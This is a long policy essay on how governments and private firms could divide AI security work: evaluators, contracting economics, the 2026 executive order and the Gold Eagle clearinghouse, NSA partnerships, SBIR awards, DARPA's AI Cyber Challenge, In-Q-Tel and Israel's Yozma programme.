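Evaluators therefore need to grow now, before the agencies' role becomes permanent. This is a change from Leicht's position the year before, when he warned in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that moving AI into national security would weaken expert criticism and democratic oversight and would be hard to undo. He also argued that people were making the move more likely by calling it inevitable, and he now comes close to doing the same.

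The argument depends on his belief that a market of evaluators can outgrow the state's capacity. This looks plausible if the comparison is with CAISI, whose yearly budget is about an eighth of what Irregular has raised. But Irregular's funding would pay for UK AISI for only about a year, and the NSA, which probably employs tens of thousands of people, is far larger than any evaluator.

Demand also limits the market. Unless the law requires developers to buy audits, evaluators can grow only as fast as developers' testing budgets and charitable donations allow. If most of the money comes from developers, evaluators will become more capable but less independent.

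Even a very large evaluator wouldn't have the NSA's knowledge of foreign intelligence operations. It could become better than the NSA at measuring what a model can do, which is most of the work in a hacking test, but not at judging which states are about to use that ability. Because the NSA's benchmark is classified, outsiders couldn't prove that their tests were better.

Irregular's failure gives officials another reason to distrust private testers, but UK AISI failed too, which gives them little reason to prefer a government agency. The responses to these failures help Leicht's case more. Anthropic and UK AISI both asked METR for an independent review, and Leicht reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were examining OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Outside evaluators evidently have expertise that developers and governments value, but there are still few of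 them if the same nonprofit has to investigate all three incidents.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give outside evaluators a formal role as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is generally a private, government-recognised body that checks whether an AI developer meets agreed standards. The government sets the conditions for recognition and can withdraw it, but doesn't need enough experts to examine every model itself. Leicht considers the bill the best AI proposal in this Congress, partly because legislation would restrain officials who now act without legislation.

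Recognition gives an IVO a reason to be strict, since it could lose its business if the government caught it approving unsafe models. But if developers choose and pay their own IVOs, they can still look for the most lenient one, so the bill's effect on independence would depend on rules for how IVOs are paid and assigned to developers. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Trahan's revised version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. IVOs would then need to judge models against something else, such as an industry standard or a developer's own published safety plan, and a developer could make its plan easier to meet by promising less.

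## Dividing the work between firms and agencies

A government that pays for a security capability must choose between hiring a company and using its own staff. Economists have studied the same choice for prisons, schools and rubbish collection. The best-known analysis, *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), argues that the choice matters only because no contract can cover everything the government wants. If one could, the government would get the same result whether it wrote its requirements into a company's contract or an employee's job description.

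### What a contract leaves out

In their model, one manager provides a service from one facility, such as a prison. The contract fixes a price and describes a basic version of the service. The manager can then put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into improving quality. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract can't reward or forbid it. The service's value to the public, B, and its running cost, C, are

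B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here *e* is the effort that goes into cutting costs and *i* is the effort that goes into improvements. The money saved is c(e), the quality lost as a result is b(e), and the gain from improvements, after paying for them, is β(i). The effort itself costs the manager e + i. What the manager does depends on who controls the facility:

1. A private contractor controls it, so it can cut costs without asking and keep all the savings. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i. The lost quality, b(e), does not appear in this expression.
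2. A public employee needs permission for every change, so the two sides bargain over savings after subtracting the lost quality. The government could also replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the share of the gain that depends on keeping the employee, he or she maximises (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

The contractor cuts costs too much and does too little to improve quality. The employee takes into account the quality lost to cost cuts, but puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. A contractor is therefore always cheaper, but its quality can be better or worse. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out is better when cost cuts do little hidden damage to quality. Public provision is better when that damage nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or employees have almost as much reason to make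 them as a contractor would.

Hart and colleagues give the example of a detention centre in New Jersey that a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract by bidding far less than a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but ESMOR could still hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Several months earlier, a government officer had complained about the centre's performance, and ESMOR had encouraged the immigration service to reassign the officer. Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence on whether private prisons are worse on average.

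### When the better choice flips

Suppose, using invented numbers, that effort costing *e* thousand dollars saves 40√e thousand dollars, and effort costing *i* thousand dollars produces improvements worth 40√i thousand. Half the value of an employee's ideas depends on keeping that employee (λ = ½). Saving a dollar causes hidden damage worth either 20 or 80 cents.

| Thousands of dollars | Contractor, 20 cents | Employee, 20 cents | Contractor, 80 cents | Employee, 80 cents |
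|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 800 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| Improvements | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Cost of effort | −500 | −41 | −500 | −26 |
| Hidden damage | −160 | −32 | −640 | −32 |
| **Net gain** | **540** | **287** | **60** | **182** |

In both cases, the contractor keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only one more dollar, because somebody else suffers the damage. The employee makes far fewer cuts when they are more harmful. The contractor is the better choice until the damage reaches about 63 cents per dollar saved, and above that the employee is better. Neither arrangement is ideal, since a manager who weighed every cost and benefit would produce a net gain of $656,000 in the first case and $416,000 in the second.

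If the employee were irreplaceable (λ = 1), the flip would come at 33 cents, because the employee would get a bigger share of the gain from improvements and so have more reason to make them. This strengthens the case for public work in AI security, where specialists are scarce, though the model leaves out the chance that they will leave for better-paid jobs.

Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut is never greater than the saving. In security, the damage can be thousands of times greater. A company that saves $100,000 by checking visitors less carefully could lose model weights that cost billions to produce. Hart and colleagues also leave competition out of their main model, though careless suppliers can lose business if customers notice poor quality. They think competition works well for schools, which parents can judge, but less well for hospitals, because patients often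 can't tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. Defences against espionage are more like hospital care, because customers have trouble judging their quality.

Hart and colleagues would have private firms make weapons, because the government can write down how a missile should perform and test whether it does, and because better designs are extremely valuable. But they would keep the armed forces public. A company that owned a country's nuclear weapons could demand a huge payment before releasing them in an emergency. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it could not act against a company until the company broke its contract, which might be too late.

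### Four security tasks

Hart and colleagues did not write about AI, but their reasoning gives different answers for different parts of AI security.

| Task | What a contract can specify | Who has the information | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching open-source software | The attack stops working, existing tests pass, maintainers accept the change | Almost everyone, because the code is public | Firms and maintainers do the work, with public money if needed |
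| Testing a model's hacking ability | Tasks, attempts, tools and computing budget, but not how hard the testers try | Developers know the model; agencies know what foreign hackers need | Firms run most tests, and an agency repeats some and adds its own |
| Attacking a data centre with classified methods | Targets, dates and limits, but not secret methods | Intelligence agencies | Agency staff |
| Vetting employees | Which records to check and by when, but not how carefully | Governments hold most of the relevant files | An agency decides; firms may collect routine records |

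Patching is the easiest work to contract out because the buyer and everyone else can inspect the result. But paying for each patch could encourage a firm to send volunteer maintainers large numbers of trivial ones. Paying the maintainers for their time would help, since they have to check every change. The government can also stop several companies from reporting the same flaw to the same volunteer.

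Testing is harder to buy because a report that a model failed a hacking task could look almost the same whether the model was incapable of it or the testers gave up too soon. Having a second team rerun part of the test, as in the Gujarat audits, limits how much a careless tester can hide. Public and private testers should check each other's work, because public testers make mistakes too, such as the misconfigured router in UK AISI's hardest network.

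Attacks with classified methods are similar to the example of the armed forces. An agency has to reveal a secret way into a computer before a contractor can use it, and the contractor could then leak it or use it for another customer. American intelligence agencies take this risk with cleared contractors. Edward Snowden was working for one when he copied a large collection of NSA documents in 2013. A private red team can do the rest of the exercise with publicly known methods, and it should probably go first, so the agency doesn't expose a valuable secret to break into a system that a publicly known method could have breached.

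Even a clear contract requirement doesn't help much if the buyer can't see whether the supplier has met it. The United States has already tried contracting out much of its vetting. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private supplier of federal background checks, of skipping a required quality review in at least 665,000 cases over more than four years. The government had paid for these cases as complete. The contract required the reviews, but the government learned of the alleged breach from a whistleblower. USIS gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case.

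### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order deals with two of these tasks, patching and testing. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the help of the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse was to stop companies from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which to fix first.

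The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create the classified hacking test and a voluntary scheme for early access. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they include companies that will use the model to find flaws in their own software. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

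Agencies missed at least one of the deadlines:

| Requirement | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directive on protecting civilian federal networks | 2 July | Issued by early September |
| Clearinghouse | 2 July | Launched on 14 July |
| Classified test | 1 August | Secret, so outsiders can't easily tell when it was ready |
| Early-access scheme | 1 August | Companies reviewed a draft on 4 August; an official called it final that month |

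K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives the launch date of the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in reports and deciding which were most urgent, using agencies' existing powers and resources.

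Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the information it collected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That information needs protection because a list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

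A reporting tool followed in August. It identifies duplicate reports and helps to check the rest (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Gold Eagle then passes flaws to software makers through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The university runs the institute with Defense Department funding, so even this government programme depends on an outside organisation for one of its main jobs.

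This division of labour suits patching, since the companies and volunteers who know the code write the fixes and the government sorts the reports. But the government may not be able to sort them fast enough, because CISA has lost almost a third of its staff and Anthropic's project alone produced tens of thousands of candidate flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

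Gold Eagle also competes with programmes for finding and fixing flaws run by the Linux Foundation and a group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, and California announced a state programme in August. If each programme keeps a separate list, volunteers will get duplicate reports again. Companies also have to consider the legal risk of sharing what they find. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

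The early-access scheme is harder to judge because the White House decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August to review the draft. An official soon described the scheme as complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that in October it was still unclear which models the scheme covered and who had seen it.

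Conner also asked whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently doesn't stop all developers, because UK AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the rules on who gives what to whom. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while a small developer may not know that its model is covered.

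### Partnerships with the NSA

Three days after the order, the president signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI use by the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) tells these agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI in most cases. They may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. This is close to the rule Hart and colleagues' reasoning would suggest, though it leaves agencies to decide what counts as unsuitable.

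The memorandum also addresses the risk that a supplier might withhold something the military needs. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers rely on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows and with limited, temporary exceptions.

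The part most relevant to AI developers gave the NSA's AI Security Center, along with the defence and energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The purpose is to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. The partnerships may include:

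- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint attacks on AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting employees
- research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and digital security at data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This would let private developers use many of the government's special assets without moving into a government building. It also fits the test for the two tasks that are hardest to contract out, since agency staff could carry out the secret attacks and decide whom to trust. But the items on the list are optional, so an agency could satisfy the memorandum just by sending companies a newsletter about threats, which would be much easier than vetting thousands of researchers.

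The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce partnerships, and companies may prefer not to reveal which defences the NSA has tested, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether agencies met the deadline. A plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power was due on 3 September. It is supposed to include high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, but only if Congress provides the money.

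The same 120 days applied to first steps towards a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, who could help when needed. A reserve might get around the government's low pay, because its members could keep their ordinary jobs. But it would create conflicts of interest if a specialist from one developer had to examine a rival's model.

### What the specialists would do first

A month after the memorandum, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, published a list of what the field should work on. They produced it in four steps:

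1. They interviewed senior specialists in AI, cybersecurity and policy to collect ideas.
2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society refined the ideas at a workshop and scored their importance.
3. Seven other experts judged how hard each idea would be to carry out.
4. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness from an idea's importance, the effort it would take and how much others were already doing about it.

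"Cost" here includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The top five ideas on the two lists are completely different:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A library of trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
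| 4 | Protected hardware for running models | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI might attack the computers it runs on |

Public-private partnerships ranked sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, where government vetting of AI staff ranked tenth. Irregular notes in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* that the most important ideas tend to need governments or large institutions, and that many of them are also among the hardest to carry out. Startups and nonprofits could begin most of the cheaper ones without waiting for the government, but only a state can threaten another state with consequences for stealing a model.

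Some of the people behind the list could profit from it. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits, and two of them co-founded the firm and own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, a subject that appears on both lists.

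Gekker and colleagues disclose all this in detail, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. Reviewers can catch an unsupported recommendation, but they can't easily tell whether another 14 people would have ranked the ideas differently, so the order within each list is weak evidence. The broader finding that specialists want the government to share threat information is more convincing, because a firm that sells its own knowledge of state hackers might lose business if agencies gave it away.

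The paper describes five kinds of partnership: secure buildings and computers, shared expertise, joint research, safety rules developed with industry, and direct funding. It estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That goal is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate. The Task Force may expect much of the work to happen before the decision, but five years from the paper's publication is mid-2031, which is later than the Task Force's target.

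Successful public-private partnerships in other fields often have contracts of more than 20 years, according to a RAND study that Gekker and colleagues cite. Long contracts give companies a reason to build expensive facilities. But longer contracts also leave more unsettled, and nobody knows what an AI data centre will need in 2046. Gekker and colleagues also note that in older partnerships the government usually developed the technology itself and could build in security from the start. With AI, companies already own the models, and the government would be trying to add security afterwards.

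### Laboratories that contractors run

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The government owns each laboratory's land, buildings and equipment, sets its mission and pays its costs. A university, company or partnership manages the laboratory for a fee and employs the scientists. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the army's atomic bomb project.

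Hiring a contractor to run a government laboratory has two attractions for AI security. The contractor can pay more than the civil service, and the government can replace it without losing the laboratory. After a series of security and management failures at Los Alamos, the government opened the contract to competition in 2003 for the first time in 60 years. The existing operator, the University of California, was part of the winning team, and most of the staff stayed. Changing the operator is therefore a way to punish managers, but it doesn't quickly change how thousands of people work.

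Hart and colleagues briefly consider a prison that the government owns but a company runs for a fixed number of years. They treat it as private because the company makes the decisions during that time. A national laboratory differs because the government reimburses the operator's costs, so the operator gains much less from hiring cheaper guards or postponing repairs. The operator also has less reason to save money, so the government has to watch its spending closely.

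Even so, this arrangement has failed at security, which an AI facility would need most. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. One contractor managed the site and another guarded it. The Energy Department's inspector general found cameras that had gone unrepaired for months and guards who had grown used to false alarms. The guard company lost its contract that autumn, but until the break-in the department hadn't noticed that the security it was paying for didn't work.

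Gekker and colleagues consider the national laboratories a natural place to start protecting AI systems because they already guard nuclear materials and secret weapons data. Competing developers would want an SL5 data centre to have a neutral operator as well as a neutral owner. A university or nonprofit would qualify, but it would have to hire many of its specialists from the same few developers.

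## Paying for research and new companies

A government can hire a company to secure a data centre or test a model only if some company knows how. No company can yet provide some of the defences AI developers need, so governments also pay for research and help new firms get started. Push funding, such as grants and investments, pays for work before there is a product, while pull funding, such as prizes and promises to buy a finished product, pays only for results.

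The tools also differ in who loses money if a project fails:

| Tool | Who bears the risk | Gap it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The government | Findings that anyone can copy, so no company can charge for them |
| Small-business award | Mostly the government, in small stages | Untested products from young companies |
| Prize | The competitors | Goals that judges can measure but nobody knows how to reach |
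| State-backed equity | The government and private investors | Companies with both government and commercial customers |
| Matching funds | The government and the recipient | Work that a company can partly afford |
| Free computing or early model access | The donor, plus the researchers' time | Researchers with ideas but no access to frontier models |

### Research grants

A research grant pays for scientists' time and equipment, and the scientists normally owe nothing if the idea fails. UK AISI employs its own researchers and also makes grants to outside ones. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million for work on AI safety and security, in grants of up to £200,000. The Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million, offered up to £1 million per project for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Amazon Web Services contributed free computing, and Anthropic was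 among the other backers. Their help allows the same public money to support more research, but some of the researchers may study a backer's models, so the backers shouldn't have a say in what they publish.

Kraprayoon proposes a US research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities. AI companies would supply models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face, and the companies would see the results early. Companies could sell products based on the research, and the government could use the research freely for its own purposes.

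This would give academics the access they need to study tampering in frontier models. But companies that supply the models would probably influence which problems the researchers study, and a startup with no model to offer might not be able to take part. Its larger rivals would then have early access to taxpayer-funded research.

The memo also proposes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including grants. Some fellows would do research, and others would serve fixed terms awarding small grants quickly. Agencies could start a smaller version without new legislation by redirecting 5 to 10% of their existing AI research money. As evidence for fast grants, Kraprayoon cites an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects had transformative results, but does not compare this with the results of slower grants.

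### Small-business awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) is the US government's main way of paying small firms to develop technology. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for SBIR. Eleven agencies take part, and they awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

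The programme has three phases:

1. Phase I pays up to $305,000 to test whether an idea could work.
2. Phase II pays up to $2 million to develop it further, usually into a prototype.
3. Phase III is the sale of the product, to an agency or anyone else. SBIR money doesn't pay for this, so the firm needs a customer or an investor.

The firm must have fewer than 500 employees and be mostly American-owned. The government takes no shares, and the firm keeps its patents. A startup could use the first two phases to build a detector for hidden behaviour in AI models, but it would be stuck at Phase III if no AI developer wanted to buy one.

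SBIR's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that agencies then stopped making new awards. President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 renewing the programme until 30 September 2031. Six months is a long time for a startup that has to pay its staff every month, and the programme could lapse again in 2031.

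The new law also requires agencies to check applicants for foreign influence. Agencies must reject a firm if its connections to certain blacklisted organisations, such as Chinese military companies, create a security risk. From fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, they must also limit how many proposals one firm can submit.

### What the awards achieved

Firms that win awards are probably better than firms that lose, so simply comparing the two groups would credit the money with success the winners would have had anyway. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by comparing applicants just above the award cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Energy Department officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing where the cutoff would fall. A competition had 11 applicants on average and usually one or two winners. The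 lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should be very similar, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) reports that winning a Phase I award, then worth up to $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell attributes the increase to the prototypes the money paid for and doubts that the prestige of winning explains it.

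A later report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. A Phase I award increased a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. It also led to 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than the firm would otherwise have had.

The larger Phase II awards, of up to $1 million, did much less for each dollar. They roughly doubled the weighted patents but had no detectable effect on jobs or revenue. There were too few applicants to use the same method, so Howell compared winners with losers, which should make the awards look better than they were. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that one reason for the weak results is that Phase II drew many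 of its applicants from firms that venture investors had not funded. Almost 40% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of them had already raised venture capital.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used the same cutoff method to compare two kinds of Air Force competition. Conventional topics asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Open topics, which began in 2018, let firms propose anything the Air Force might need. The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

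| Effect of winning a Phase I award | Open | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later military contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly lower |
| Chance of winning more SBIR awards | No effect | Probably higher |

Open awards did better even though they were worth about $50,000, a third of the Conventional amount. The estimates are imprecise, and one of the four authors works for the Air Force. Open topics also attracted different firms, with more from places like Silicon Valley. To check whether this difference explained the result, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional topic before applying to an Open one. Winning an Open award still raised these firms' chance of a later military contract,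 by about 15 percentage points.

Open topics could help with AI security because officials may not know what to ask for, and a startup may already sell banks a tool that would also protect a military network. But the awards seem to have worked partly because firms could develop one product for both markets. Their success is much weaker evidence that open topics would produce defences with no commercial customers, which an agency would probably have to specify itself.

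### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, some of which didn't depend on the final result. Seven small businesses received $1 million each to help them take part, and each finalist won $2 million in the semifinal. Prizes alone would have excluded teams that couldn't afford two years of work with no guarantee of payment.

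Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that the AI models couldn't simply remember the answers. Teams scored points for four things:

- An input that triggered a flaw earned 1 to 2 points.
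- A patch that fixed the flaw and kept the program working earned 3 to 6.
- A correct judgement about another tool's warning earned 0.5 to 1.
- Grouping related findings into one report could gain or lose up to 7.

Late answers earned as little as half the points, and teams that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of their score. The organisers based the scoring on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. This gave teams a reason to check their findings, work that volunteer maintainers often have to do when companies send them reports.

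| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found (not planted) | 1 | 18 |

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used different programs and newer AI models than the earlier round, so the improvement wasn't all due to the teams. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

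DARPA put the average cost per task at about $152, but a "task" could be any of the four scoring items, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final. That comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, although several teams often patched the same one. Neither figure includes the prizes or the teams' salaries.

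Reliable engineering mattered more than clever methods. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, mainly because its system kept working. The systems in second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through, probably after running out of disk space on one very large program. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on competing teams, including the winning one, estimate that a system using only standard methods could have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably.

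To accept the prizes, the finalists had to release their systems for anyone to use. But more than six months after the final, all seven were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud system, which had since shut down, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines. "Largely unusable" may be a little strong, since four teams had published a version or instructions for running their systems elsewhere. Chin and colleagues, most of them from Georgia Tech, then built software that lets such systems run on an ordinary machine. With it, they ran Team Atlanta's system on eight open-source projects and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious.

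DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. Theori now sells its system, but by then it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the tool would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use it.

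The prize got seven working systems built, but it paid for performance in a contest. A later contest could withhold part of the money until an outside organisation has run the winning system on its own computers.

### In-Q-Tel

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 to invest in startups whose products could help American intelligence agencies. It is legally independent and nonprofit, but the government gives it about $100 million a year, according to German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*. An investment usually works like this:

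1. In-Q-Tel's staff look at about 1,000 companies a year, with the agencies' needs in mind.
2. They examine a promising company's technology and finances, and whether it poses a security risk.
3. In-Q-Tel invests alongside private venture capital firms and may also pay the company to adapt its product for an agency.
4. The agency tests the product and decides whether to keep using it.

In-Q-Tel typically buys $250,000 to $500,000 of a company's shares, while its development agreements can be worth up to $5 million, according to In-Q-Tel vice president Rubinson (2026) in *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*. It never takes control, though it may send an observer to board meetings. This makes it more like a demanding early customer than an ordinary venture fund. For example, when a startup's communications blimp tore apart in a demonstration, the agency that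 wanted it suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked.

In-Q-Tel has said that private investors typically put in about $40 for every dollar it invests. But it looks for companies that private investors also like, so its investment may not have attracted the $40. The defence company Anduril shows how hard it is to assign credit. In-Q-Tel backed it early, and Howell and colleagues count it as a success for the Air Force's Open topics, but it also had wealthy private investors.

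In-Q-Tel judges itself by how many products agencies test and adopt. Many of those deals are secret, so outsiders can't check its record. Some news outlets have criticised it because a few board members had ties to companies it backed, and because it pays its chief executive $2 million a year even though it is a nonprofit.

In-Q-Tel could introduce AI security startups to the agencies that know most about foreign attackers, because its partners include the NSA, Cyber Command and the nuclear weapons agency NNSA. It wants companies to have some customers outside government, but that market can be too small to interest ordinary venture capital. A startup that sells monitoring tools to both banks and intelligence agencies would qualify, but a company making parts for SL5 data centres might not, because it would have almost no commercial customers.

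### Israel's Yozma programme

A government can also put money into private funds and let their managers choose the companies. In 1993 Israel had many engineers but hardly any venture capital. Its government created a $100 million programme called Yozma and put most of the money into ten new private funds. Each fund needed an Israeli financial institution and an experienced foreign investor as partners. The state contributed up to $8 million, or 40% of the fund, and the partners could buy out the state's share within five years for roughly what the state had paid plus interest.

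Suppose private partners put in $12 million and the state $8 million. If the fund grew to $60 million, the partners could buy out the state for about $10 million and keep $50 million, whereas an ordinary 60% share would be worth $36 million. If the fund shrank to $10 million, they wouldn't buy out the state, and both would lose half their money. The partners therefore had a strong reason to choose good companies. An earlier Israeli programme, Inbal, had instead guaranteed investors against most of their losses, and its funds did poorly.

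Private partners bought out the state in eight of the ten funds, and Israel's venture capital industry became one of the largest in the world relative to its economy. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much Yozma contributed, and Israel had other advantages. Hundreds of thousands of immigrants, many of them engineers, had recently arrived from the former Soviet Union, and a worldwide technology boom followed. Israel's military also trained many future founders, including Gil Shwed, who co-founded the security company Check Point in 1993 with money from another software company, not from Yozma.

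The comparison with AI security is also limited because Yozma solved a shortage of capital. American investors already have plenty of money for security startups, and they avoid funding defences against the most capable states mainly because few customers would buy them. A new Yozma would raise investors' returns on successful companies without adding customers.

### Matching funds and free AI

Yozma required private partners to invest $3 for every $2 from the state. The April 2026 law added a matching scheme to SBIR too. An agency can award up to $30 million to a firm that has already won a Phase II award, provided the firm raises the same amount from new private investors or other federal programmes. This could help a security startup turn a prototype into a product. However, the Congressional Research Service says agencies may spend at most 0.5% of their SBIR money on these awards. At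 2022 spending levels, that would be $22 million a year across the whole government, which is less than one maximum award.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, has made a much larger proposal. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro call for a one-time $500 million matching credit programme to help pay for using frontier AI models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems. They don't specify who could apply, how officials would choose between applicants or how much recipients would have to contribute.

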